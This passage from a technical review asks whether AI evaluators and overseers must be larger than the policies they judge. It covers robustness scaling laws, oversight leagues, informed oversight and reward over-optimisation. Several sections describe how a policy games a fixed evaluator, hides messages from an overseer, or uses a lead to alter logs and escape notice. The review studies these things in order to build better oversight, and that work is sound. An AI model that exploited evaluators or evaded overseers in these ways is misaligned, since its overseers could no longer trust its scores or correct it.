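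where c is a constant that depends on the data distribution. The two labels are 2 apart, so the average of f is at least 1 away from one of them. Setting t = 1 shows that f outputs that label on a random input with a probability of only about e^(−d/L²), leaving out constants. Roughly half of the n examples carry that label, so the probability that f fits them all is of the order of e^(−nd/L²).

A network with p parameters of limited size can compute roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. By the union bound, the probability that any of them fits the data is at most

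$$e^{\,p \,-\, nd/L^2}$$

This is negligible unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so nd is about 154 million. The table gives the smallest possible L for networks of several sizes, with all constants and the factor ε/σ set to 1.

| Parameters | Smallest possible L |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 55 |
| 1.5 million | 10 |
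| 36 million | 2.1 |
| 154 million | 1 |

A network with one parameter per image has enough parameters to fit the labels, but somewhere its output must be steep enough that moving the input by 0.018 changes the output by 1, which would take a confident +1 to an undecided 0. Typical images lie about 1 apart in these units. Fitting the same labels smoothly takes about 3,000 times as many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also constructed a smooth function that fits n images of dimension d with n(d + 1) parameters, so the bound can't be improved much.

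The estimate of 154 million parameters is probably too high, because real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels. Bubeck and Sellke suggest replacing d with an effective dimension, though they call the resulting estimates highly speculative. For the 60,000 handwritten digits that Mądry and colleagues used, an effective dimension of 15 to 150 gives about 1 to 10 million parameters. In their experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at 200,000 parameters and reached roughly 95% at 3 million. If CIFAR-10 had an effective dimension of 100, its estimate would drop to 5 million.

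For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks at the time had 100 million to 1 billion. They raised the possibility that ImageNet models were not yet robust simply because they were too small. But they also cited an estimate that ImageNet's effective dimension is only about 40, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters. Robustly trained networks had already reached that size. Bubeck and Sellke doubted that such estimates measure the right quantity for their theorem. The theorem therefore gives little practical guidance on model size until someone can measure effective dimension more reliably.

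Isoperimetry is a strong assumption too. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that for general data distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n, the number of training examples, may be enough. For CIFAR-10 that would be on the order of 50,000 parameters rather than 154 million. A developer can also avoid the law by stopping training before the network starts to fit noise. Compressing a large trained network into a small one does not help, because nearly the same bound still applies to the small network.

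The attacker's size does not appear in the law, so the law does not support a rule about the capacity ratio. As in Arora and colleagues' theorem, the evaluator needs a certain absolute size, which here depends on its data. That size is only a necessary condition, and a network with a trillion parameters can still have a very large L.

### Image classifiers and the limits of scale

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with between 36 and 266 million parameters. They varied the loss, the strength of the attack used in training, the length of training and whether the data included a million synthetic images. For each level of training compute they took the best result and fitted a power law:

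$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{compute})^{0.01}$$

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, enough to raise it from 60% to 61.4%. Reaching 70% would take about 5 million times the compute, though this estimate is very rough because it changes enormously with small changes in the exponent. The study's networks also fell short of published results. One that followed an earlier recipe reached 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6%, and Debenedetti and colleagues could not find the reason. They found that robustness grew considerably faster with compute when the training data included synthetic images, and that model size then mattered more.

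Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took up the question of data. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and modelled the loss as

$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. With good synthetic data, the best use of ten times the compute was to make the network about 3 times as large and train it on about 3.3 times as many images.

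By this standard, the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same compute on more images, reached 71.59%, about one percentage point higher. The fitted law also predicts that a network half the optimal size can be equally robust with only about 10% more training compute, if it trains on about 2.2 times as many images. A developer could therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to run an evaluator of this kind by using slightly more in training.

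Their best network reached 73.71% after training on 300 million different synthetic images. Even with an effective dimension of 100, the law of robustness would require about 30 billion parameters for a dataset that size, around a hundred times as many as these networks have. The law probably does not apply here because a network that trains on each image only a few times does not fit the noise in the labels.

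The fitted term E implies robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with unlimited compute and perfect data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, nearly a billion times the compute of the best network, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. Extrapolating that far from networks of this size is risky, but Bartoldson and colleagues found independent support for the ceiling by showing people the 2,629 test images on which their best network had failed under attack.

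They judged 727 of those images to be invalid because the attack had removed any clear trace of the original object or created what looked like a different one. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The three participants were members of the research team, so the sample is small and not very independent. Still, their judgements suggest that robust accuracy counts some sensible answers as errors. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

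Network design and training time have contributed as much as size to recent gains. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained transformers of two sizes on synthetic data. ViT-B has about a third as many parameters as the earlier record-holder, and ViT-L has a comparable number. The training times below are relative to the first row and are calculated from the paper's reported training speeds.

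| Network | Passes through the data | Relative training time | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 2,000 | 1 | 71.31% |
| ViT-B | 6,000 | 3 | 72.52% |
| ViT-L | 2,000 | 3.3 | 72.17% |
| ViT-L | 10,000 | 16 | 74.97% |

Training the small network longer and switching to the large one each took about three times the training time, and training longer gained slightly more. The 0.35-point difference is too small to establish which is better, because Wu and colleagues report a single score for each run. Training the large network longer gave the best result.

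*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a highest score of 75.28% on RobustBench, the standard leaderboard, whose CIFAR-10 models date from 2018 to 2024. The leading entry is Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, with its internal features altered after training by the method in *MeanSparse* (2024). This raised robust accuracy by about 1.6 points without enlarging the network.

Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. The leading robust model labels 93.6% of them correctly, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, so the robust model makes about 13 times as many errors. Part of the difference comes from architecture. Bunzel found that robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary classifier by 12.0 points on average, but ordinary classifiers of the same or similar design by only 7.6. An evaluator hardened in this way would still misjudge unmanipulated inputs more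 often, which could outweigh the benefit if attacks are rare.

### Language models without adversarial training

Image classifiers are small by current standards, and these studies kept the test attack fixed. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, covered a wider range of sizes and also varied the attacker's effort. They built classifiers from two families of language models: Pythia, whose models all trained on the same text, and Qwen2.5, which is more capable. The Pythia classifiers had 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 ones had 0.5 to 14 billion. The six classification tasks included detecting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. Two came from human comparisons of answers, the same kind of data that developers use to train reward models.

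Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, though, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. When the task was to pick the longer of two words, size made no visible difference. The trends were even weaker for Qwen2.5, perhaps because its models covered a narrower range of sizes.

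Ability at the task does not explain the pattern. Even the smallest Pythia model classified 98% of ordinary spam messages correctly, which left the larger models little room to improve on these, yet their resistance to attack still varied. Good results on ordinary inputs are therefore poor evidence that an evaluator will stay accurate when something is optimising against it.

Howe and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5 that had already received safety training and found that the larger the model, the less often an attack got it to answer harmful requests. They attribute this to larger models learning more from the same amount of safety training.

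### When attacker and defender both spend more

The Pythia and smaller Qwen2.5 classifiers then went through repeated rounds of adversarial training. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and on balance they needed more of it.

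Howe and colleagues plotted the compute an attack needs for a 2% success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the adversarial training compute doubles the compute an attack needs. The slope was below 1 at every model size, so if both sides double their compute on a model of fixed size, the attack succeeds more often. However, as models grew, attacks needed more compute to overcome the same amount of adversarial training. If that continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

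Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the data that Howe and colleagues had released, after registering the method in advance. The question was how much defence compute a model needs before a fixed attack succeeds at most 10% of the time, without losing more than two points of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Across eight Pythia sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, the compute needed on the spam task grew as

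$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60}$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. The largest of these models is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so its defence took roughly 33 times as much compute. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to N. The share of pretraining compute that the defence needed therefore fell, from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

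At first sight, the two analyses seem to disagree about who benefits from scale. But Howe and colleagues measured their slopes by holding model size fixed while both budgets grew, whereas Canale held the attack fixed while the model grew. A single formula can produce both results. Suppose that after a developer has spent D on adversarial training, an attack on a model with N parameters needs compute A to reach its target success rate, where

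$$A = k\,N^{0.7}D^{0.5}$$

The exponents are illustrative, chosen to match both findings. At a fixed size, quadrupling D only doubles A, so the attacker gains when both sides use four times as much compute. Canale's attacker always makes the same number of attempts to improve the attack, and each attempt runs the model, so the attacker's compute grows in proportion to N. Setting A proportional to N makes D proportional to N^0.6.

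The next table applies the formula to several changes, all relative to the same starting point.

| Change in the model | Defence compute | Attack compute needed | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same size | ×100 | ×10 | ×10 |
| 100 times larger | ×1 | ×25 | ×0.25 |
| 100 times larger | ×16 | ×100 | ×1 |
| 100 times larger | ×100 | ×250 | ×2.5 |

Enlarging an evaluator helps the defender most when the budget for adversarial training grows with it. In the second row, the developer enlarges the model without increasing that budget, and an attacker needs fewer attempts than before, although each takes more compute. In the last row, the developer spends a constant share of pretraining compute on adversarial training, and the attacker needs more attempts and more compute for each.

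Canale's exponent may be too low. To keep costs similar, Howe and colleagues gave the smallest model 60 rounds of adversarial training and the largest of these eight only 5, and they strengthened the training attacks more slowly for the small models. Canale points out that this probably inflated the small models' costs, which would make costs appear to grow more slowly with model size than they do. The four smallest models were all trained the same way, but on their own they give an exponent anywhere between −0.37 and 0.87, too wide a range to show whether Canale's estimate is too low. The exponent also appears to rise with model size, though the evidence falls just short of statistical significance.

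Results on other tasks suggest the same trend. The exponent was 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for checking whether two passwords matched, and 0.49 for comparing word lengths, although the interval for the last estimate was too wide for a firm conclusion. Every estimate comes from classifiers with at most 2.6 billion parameters, so extrapolating to an evaluator hundreds of times larger would be a guess.

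### Attacks that training did not cover

All these exponents apply to a defender trained on the kind of attack it later faces. When Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on a much weaker attack, no model of any size met Canale's target against the strong one. The strong attack's lowest success rate at any point in training was between 15% and 35%, depending on the task. Mądry and colleagues had found the same pattern with one-step attacks on images.

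When the new attack differed only slightly from the one used in training, larger models kept most of their resistance, while the resistance of smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the attack differed more, no size of model reliably kept its resistance. Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models also generalise better to unfamiliar attacks, but that resisting the most different attacks would take models larger than those they tested.

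The board game Go is a more extreme case because the defender plays far better than any human. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that reliably beat a superhuman Go program, even though the adversaries played ordinary Go badly. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several ways to repair the weakness, including repeated rounds of adversarial training and a different network architecture. Some of the repaired programs resisted the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

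A policy that trains for a long time against one evaluator is in a similar position to these adversaries, since it only has to find the evaluator's weaknesses, not match its general ability. By contrast, *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) studied general-purpose language models that attacked other models in conversation without first training against them. Their success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

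### Does longer reasoning make a model more robust?

A developer can let an evaluator reason for longer before each judgment instead of enlarging it. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work from the same year by Zaremba and colleagues, who found that longer reasoning drove the success rate of several text attacks towards zero. The benefit was much smaller for altered images. Attacks on a version of OpenAI's o1 model that accepts images succeeded 46% of the time at first, and 39% with the most reasoning shown.

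McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input. A model that misreads the image from the start will reason at length about the wrong thing. If they are right, reasoning should add most to models that training on similar inputs has already made fairly robust.

McDonald and colleagues tested three versions of LLaVA, an open model that answers questions about images. The versions differed in how much adversarial training they had received, and averaged 1.0, 20.1 and 61.5 on four tasks under attack. The researchers then added an instruction to ignore any text in the image, and attacked each model to make it repeat a particular sentence. They measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce that sentence.

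| Adversarial training | Attacker's loss, no instruction | Attacker's loss, with instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction greatly strengthened the most robust model, made almost no difference to the middle one and did not protect the model without adversarial training. Each figure averages only two runs, but the gap between the top and bottom rows is much larger than the variation between runs. McDonald and colleagues also tested models with 72 and 90 billion parameters and concluded that differences in scale do not explain the pattern.

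A reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gave a similar result. Longer reasoning added little robustness until McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, and then it helped considerably. In one example, the attacked photograph showed a weevil, a beetle with a distinctive snout. The original model mentioned the snout four times in its reasoning, but concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times.

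Reasoning compute is therefore a poor substitute for adversarial training when the evaluator misperceives what it is judging. On text, where Zaremba and colleagues saw large gains, it may be a more efficient way to strengthen an evaluator than adding parameters. But McDonald and colleagues note that the benefit shrinks on text too when attackers can use the model's gradients.

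## What do GANs predict for AI oversight, and where does the comparison break down?

In all the experiments so far, someone knew the right answer. The discriminators learned from real images, and the attacks on classifiers started from inputs with known labels. Overseers of an advanced AI system may have neither, so these results may not apply to oversight. The boldest argument from GANs to oversight concludes that an evaluator must stay ahead of the policy throughout training.

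### Oversight leagues

This argument dates from 2022 and supports a training scheme called an oversight league. It makes five assumptions:

1. Nobody will define human values exactly before very powerful AI systems exist, so developers will have to rely on an imperfect evaluator.
2. A sufficiently capable policy can game any fixed evaluator, and a policy that keeps improving faster than its evaluator will eventually game that evaluator too.
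3. Human evaluators cannot improve fast enough to keep up.
4. A policy can learn from an evaluator that is slightly ahead of it, but not from one that is far ahead.
5. Even a small lead for the policy is catastrophic, because the policy can use it to escape the evaluator's notice and make the lead permanent.

If all five hold, the evaluator must be automated, keep learning, and improve at least as fast as the policy. In an oversight league, the policy and the evaluator train against each other's current and past versions, an idea borrowed from AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. Unlike the policy, the evaluator gets extra help from training on adversarial examples, on simulated future versions of the policy, and on inputs that an algorithm has optimised for the highest possible score, which it learns to reject.

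The scheme calls for a lead in capability. Extra parameters are one obvious way to get it, though not the only one.

### Can a single scale rank evaluators and policies?

An evaluator can stay "ahead" of a policy only if both are measured on the same scale. The proposal defines an evaluator's capability as its ability to avoid being gamed, which makes it almost true by definition that a policy can game a less capable evaluator. But a developer could then find out which was ahead only after the gaming had happened. To be useful, the scale has to be something developers can measure beforehand, such as test performance.

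The attacks on Go programs suggest that there may be no single scale of ability. The adversaries beat a superhuman program that beats the best human players, yet human amateurs beat the adversaries. No ranking in which the higher-ranked player always wins can fit these results, because it would have to place the adversary above the program, the program above the amateur, and the amateur above the adversary.

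Skills can also be uneven. Suppose an evaluator rates 9 out of 10 at arithmetic and 4 at knowing the literature, while the policy rates 6 at both. The evaluator has the higher average, 6.5 to 6, but training will still reward the policy for inventing sources because the evaluator misses those errors. To prevent this, the evaluator has to be better than the policy at every skill that training can exploit. If it had a 95% chance of being better at each of 20 independent skills, it would be better at all of them only 36% of the time. The problem shrinks if both systems are so generally intelligent that their skills are fairly even, but skill can be uneven even within a single game, as the Go program's weakness showed.

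A policy does not need much capability to exploit an evaluator. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked the maxout network with a single calculation that involved no understanding of digits. The training algorithm does much of the search for flaws in the evaluator by reinforcing any answer that happens to trigger one, whether or not the policy was trying to find it. How soon a fixed evaluator fails therefore depends on how hard training optimises against it, as well as on which side is more capable.

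Some fixed evaluators may never fail. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones. Even a far more capable policy cannot get a false theorem past it unless the checker has a bug or someone has stated the theorem wrongly. The 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, argues more broadly that checking is generally easier than discovering, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple verifier. Undergraduates, for example, learn quantum mechanics, which took thousands of years to discover.

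This weakens the assumption that people cannot keep up with the systems they evaluate, at least for work that comes with a checkable explanation. It helps less with questions like whether a company's plan will still look wise in ten years.

### How large a lead, and for how long?

The assumption that a policy can learn only from an evaluator slightly ahead of it was inspired by GANs, which work despite constant imbalances between the two networks. But Adlam and colleagues generally got better results with larger discriminators across the thousandfold range of sizes they tested, which does not point to a narrow useful range, at least in size. A near-perfect discriminator can leave the generator without a useful gradient, but changing the loss or penalizing the discriminator's slope often fixes that.

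A policy trained by reinforcement learning does not use the evaluator's slope at all. In the simplest method, the update follows

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r(y)] = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where y is an answer, r(y) its score, b the average score and π_θ(y) the probability that the policy gives that answer. The slope on the right belongs to the policy, so the evaluator can be completely flat, for example by scoring every answer 0 or 1. The policy still learns if some of its answers score better than others.

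The difficulty returns if every answer fails. If a policy succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, 99% of its batches of 100 answers will contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. Easier tasks or partial credit can solve this problem without making the evaluator less capable.

The remaining assumption, that a brief lead for the policy cannot be reversed, does not hold for GANs. In the Dirac-GAN, the generator can overshoot the right answer several times and training can still converge. When BigGAN collapsed, its developers went back to a saved version. But a generator only makes samples, whereas an AI agent might use its lead to alter logs or copy data, and restoring old weights would not undo that. The developer also has to notice the lead, which requires a check the policy has not learned to pass. The assumption is much more plausible for agents that can act outside the training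 environment than for models whose answers are only scored and stored.

### Five predictions

The earlier evidence supports more modest claims than the oversight league's, and experiments on AI systems can test most of them.

| Prediction | Main evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A policy can satisfy a small evaluator while held-out evaluators find no improvement. | Generators fooled 8-channel discriminators but not held-out ones. | Held-out scores rise whenever training scores do, even with small evaluators. |
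| A larger evaluator keeps helping beyond equal size, with no threshold there. | Larger discriminators usually helped, whether or not they were already the larger network. | Results change abruptly near a capacity ratio of 1. |
| A fixed evaluator fails sooner than an updated one. | A generator fully optimised against a frozen discriminator produces only the sample it rates highest. | Updating the evaluator does not delay failure. |
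| Size without adversarial training gives little robustness. | Larger language-model classifiers were not reliably harder to fool. | Large evaluators withstand optimisation without such training. |
| In the worst case, no practical size is enough unless the evaluator has some other advantage. | Small pseudorandom generators can fool much larger discriminators. | Someone proves that local pseudorandom generators do not exist. |

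The prediction about equal size bears most directly on whether overseers must outscale the systems they evaluate. Both theory and experiment support it, and neither Arora and colleagues' theorem nor the law of robustness depends on the opponent's size. But the prediction assumes enough data. When Yang and colleagues trained on few images, the larger discriminator did worse.

The worst-case prediction is the hardest to test because it depends on an unproved cryptographic assumption and ordinary training may never find the policy it describes. Experiments can more easily test the prediction's other half by giving a small evaluator an advantage, such as a reference answer, and measuring how much larger an evaluator without it must be to perform as well.

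### Real data and free labels

A discriminator learns from examples of what the generator is supposed to produce. An overseer has something similar when a task comes with a known answer or a set of tests, but there may be no correct version to compare a new research proposal with.

Real data also lets a GAN label its training examples without human inspection. When the generator makes 64 images, the discriminator can train on 64 new examples known to be generated. A reward model needs new judgments of which answers are good, and an answer that exploits the reward model may also fool the person judging it. The prediction that updating helps therefore depends on where the new labels come from. Unlike a discriminator, which can be corrected after every step, an overseer may have to wait for people to work out what went wrong.

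Oversight leagues avoid this burden by assuming that inputs optimised for the highest score are bad, so that the evaluator can learn to reject them automatically. This assumption is reasonable while the policy is weak. As the policy improves, some of the highest-scoring answers may deserve their scores, and the evaluator would then learn to reject good work.

GANs have the same limitation. Suppose a discriminator learns to tell a policy's answers from those of human experts, and the policy finds an excellent answer that experts almost never give. If experts give that answer with probability 0.001 and the policy gives it with probability 0.5, the best discriminator outputs 0.001/0.501, or about 0.002. It rejects the answer as unlike the experts' work, however good the answer is. GANs are trained to imitate, so their results are weak evidence about judging a system that should do better than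 its examples.

In another respect, the overseer's task is easier. A generator has to reproduce the full variety of the data, but a person who asks for a working program usually needs only one program. The failure described in the theorem on limited variety may not matter much in such cases.

### Scores instead of gradients

A generator also learns more from each judgment than a policy that receives only a score. For a 32-by-32-pixel colour image, the discriminator's gradient contains 3,072 numbers, each giving the effect of changing one colour value. Estimating the same gradient from scores alone, by changing one value at a time, would take 3,073 scores. A policy should therefore need more attempts than a generator to find an evaluator's weaknesses.

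Giving a policy only the evaluator's scores, and not its gradients, probably delays gaming without preventing it. A policy may receive millions of scores during training, and it needs only one type of overrated answer that it can repeat, so a short experiment that finds no gaming is weak evidence that a small evaluator is safe. Withholding gradients also offers less protection if someone can study a copy of the evaluator and compute them directly.

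### Mode collapse and over-optimisation

Mode collapse and over-optimisation can both leave a model repeating one kind of output, but they have different causes. The best discriminator's score for an image depends on how often the generator produces it, so the score falls if the generator produces too many copies. A reward model normally gives an answer the same score whether the policy produces it once or a million times.

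A policy can therefore lose variety even when its reward model is perfectly accurate. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy π₀, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers deserve scores of 1.0 and 0.9 and start out equally common. With β = 0.1, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as common as the other. With β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as common, and the second answer practically disappears. The evaluator has made no mistake.

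The entry *mode collapse* on the pseudonymous writer Gwern's website describes such a loss of variety in language models tuned on human preferences. The loss shows up across many outputs but is easy to miss in casual use. Models without this tuning can also lose variety by training on text from models that have lost it. A larger reward model would not solve this problem if it still scored one answer at a time.

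Over-optimisation happens only when the evaluator is wrong. Suppose there are three kinds of answer. Poor answers have a score and true value of 0, good answers have a score and true value of 1, and flawed answers have a score of 2 but a true value of 0. At the start, 50% are poor, 49.9% are good and 0.1% are flawed. The same formula gives the following results as the penalty weakens.

| Penalty β | Share of flawed answers | Average score (proxy reward) | Average true value (gold reward) |
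|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.98 | 0.02 |

At first, training mostly replaces poor answers with good ones, so the score and the true value rise together. Later, flawed answers become more common than good ones. Before training, the reward model was wrong about only one answer in a thousand, so it would have scored well on a test of ordinary answers. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* attributes the misleading gains to regions of the reward model that do not correspond to real use.

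Participants in a 2022 discussion below Barak and Edelman's essay confused these failures. Barak imagined a company that trained one AI system to write code and another to find bugs in it. He wrote that if the company trained them jointly, it would have to avoid a bad equilibrium, as in GANs, but that this was well understood. One commenter disagreed, arguing that collapse would work very differently here because it would depend on how the company divided up the work and how well people could judge one system with another's help. The commenter compared those people to laypeople trying to settle a dispute between two senior Amazon engineers. Barak replied that he had meant only that the problem was well known, not that anyone had solved it.

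A second commenter asked for evidence that large GANs still had the problem, pointing to BigGAN. *GAN Discriminators Don't Generalize?*, another online discussion, gives this doubt some support. It quotes BigGAN's developers as finding that training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images, but tended to collapse on the smaller ImageNet. However, a stable run can still produce too little variety, and neither result shows whether a large evaluator resists being fooled.

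Barak's own example of a failing supervisor was an over-optimised reward model, the subject of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), already public in draft. A co-author said in the discussion that GAN mode collapse was largely unrelated to over-optimisation. The study's reward models had trained only on the original policy's answers, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps training on new samples. The co-author expected this continued training to reduce over-optimisation.

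The example with three kinds of answer supports the distinction, but GANs are still relevant because the cases where generators fooled small discriminators resemble over-optimisation more closely than mode collapse does. Mode collapse is a poor guide to how overseers fail, and its absence from a large GAN would be poor evidence that overseers are safe.

### Overseers that know less than the policy

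An evaluator can be more intelligent than a policy and still lack information that the policy has. Christiano has written about this as the informed oversight problem. In *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a strong agent B scores each output y of a weaker agent A, and the score B(y) is meant to estimate the output's true value, U(y). If A cannot predict B's errors, its best way to get a high score is to aim for high true value. But while producing y, A may have had thoughts that B did not have, and A can use them to predict where B will be wrong.

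One of jessicat's examples is a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. A solves it but outputs only some of the numbers. B can find solutions of its own, but most of them do not match A's numbers, so B cannot easily tell whether those numbers belong to a valid solution. In this case, B can simply require A to show the whole solution and then check it.

That remedy does not work when the evaluator has to check that something is absent. Suppose B's task is to reward pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages, but B cannot detect such messages. It gives a clean picture and a tampered one the same score, so it cannot reward A for leaving messages out.

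A similar example uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A is supposed to output a random string, and must not output the result of applying the function to 111 followed by a short string x. If x has 100 bits, A can cheat by computing the function once. To detect this, B would have to try up to 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities, which would take about 40 billion years at a trillion attempts per second. An evaluator with a thousand times the computing power would still need up to 40 million years. A could reveal x to prove that it had cheated, but it has no comparable way to prove that it had not.

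This is the reverse of Hair and Sahai's encryption scheme, because here the policy, not the evaluator, holds the key. The policy's advantage comes from its own history, whereas the pseudorandom generators fool discriminators because of a limit on computation. Giving the evaluator better access to that history could remove the advantage without making the evaluator larger.

To remedy this, jessicat considers letting B observe A's thought processes as well as its output. This would give B the information it needs only if B could interpret A's internal workings, which may be hard when the two systems have different designs. Written reasoning is easier to read, but it may leave out information that B needs.

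An overseer could also refuse to reward anything it does not understand. That would exclude useful actions whose benefits are hard to explain, so the policy might do little better than the overseer could do alone. It would not exclude every harmful action, because an overseer can understand why an action is useful and still miss a side effect. People choosing their own actions miss side effects by accident, whereas training selects for actions with missed side effects whenever those effects raise the score.

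## What happens when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model of a different size?

In 2022, Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that most later work on reward-model size builds on. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to supply the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. They then froze each proxy and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against it, so the capacity ratio of proxy to policy ranged from 0.0025 to 2.5.

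The gold reward first rose and then fell, whether the policy was optimised by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a question and the answer with the highest proxy score is selected.

### How far can optimisation go before it does harm?

The gold reward depends on how far optimisation has moved the policy from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised policy π and the initial policy π₀:

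$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If the optimised policy gives each of its answers twice as often as the initial policy did, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10.0 for 60,000. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so the formulas use its square root, d. Measured from the initial policy's score, the gold reward is

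$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation lowers the gold reward. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They attribute β mainly to answers that differ from those the proxy was trained on.

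The best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β), where its derivative is zero, and the peak height is α²/(4β). The table shows the gold reward for α = 1 and two values of β.

| d | Gold reward, β = 0.1 | Gold reward, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 12 | −2.4 | 4.8 |

Halving β doubles both the height of the peak and its distance from the start. These coefficients are only illustrative. Reaching d = 5 with best-of-n sampling would take about 200 billion answers per question.

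For reinforcement learning, the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its position is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79. In the reinforcement-learning runs, α hardly changed with the proxy's size, so nearly all the benefit of a larger proxy came through a smaller β.

As the proxies grew, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. This trend did not shift where the proxy reached the policy's size, which supports the prediction that there is no threshold at a capacity ratio of 1. There seems to be a minimum size far below the policy's. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance, and Gao and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

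One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, at 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, the top answer was about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though, and the gold scores are themselves a model's estimates. Out of 30,000 answers, the proxy's top choice was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

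A penalty on KL divergence, the usual safeguard, raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Its effect was much like that of stopping training early, so it could not replace a better proxy.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward and found that the formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. In those experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

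### Does a larger policy exploit the same evaluator more?

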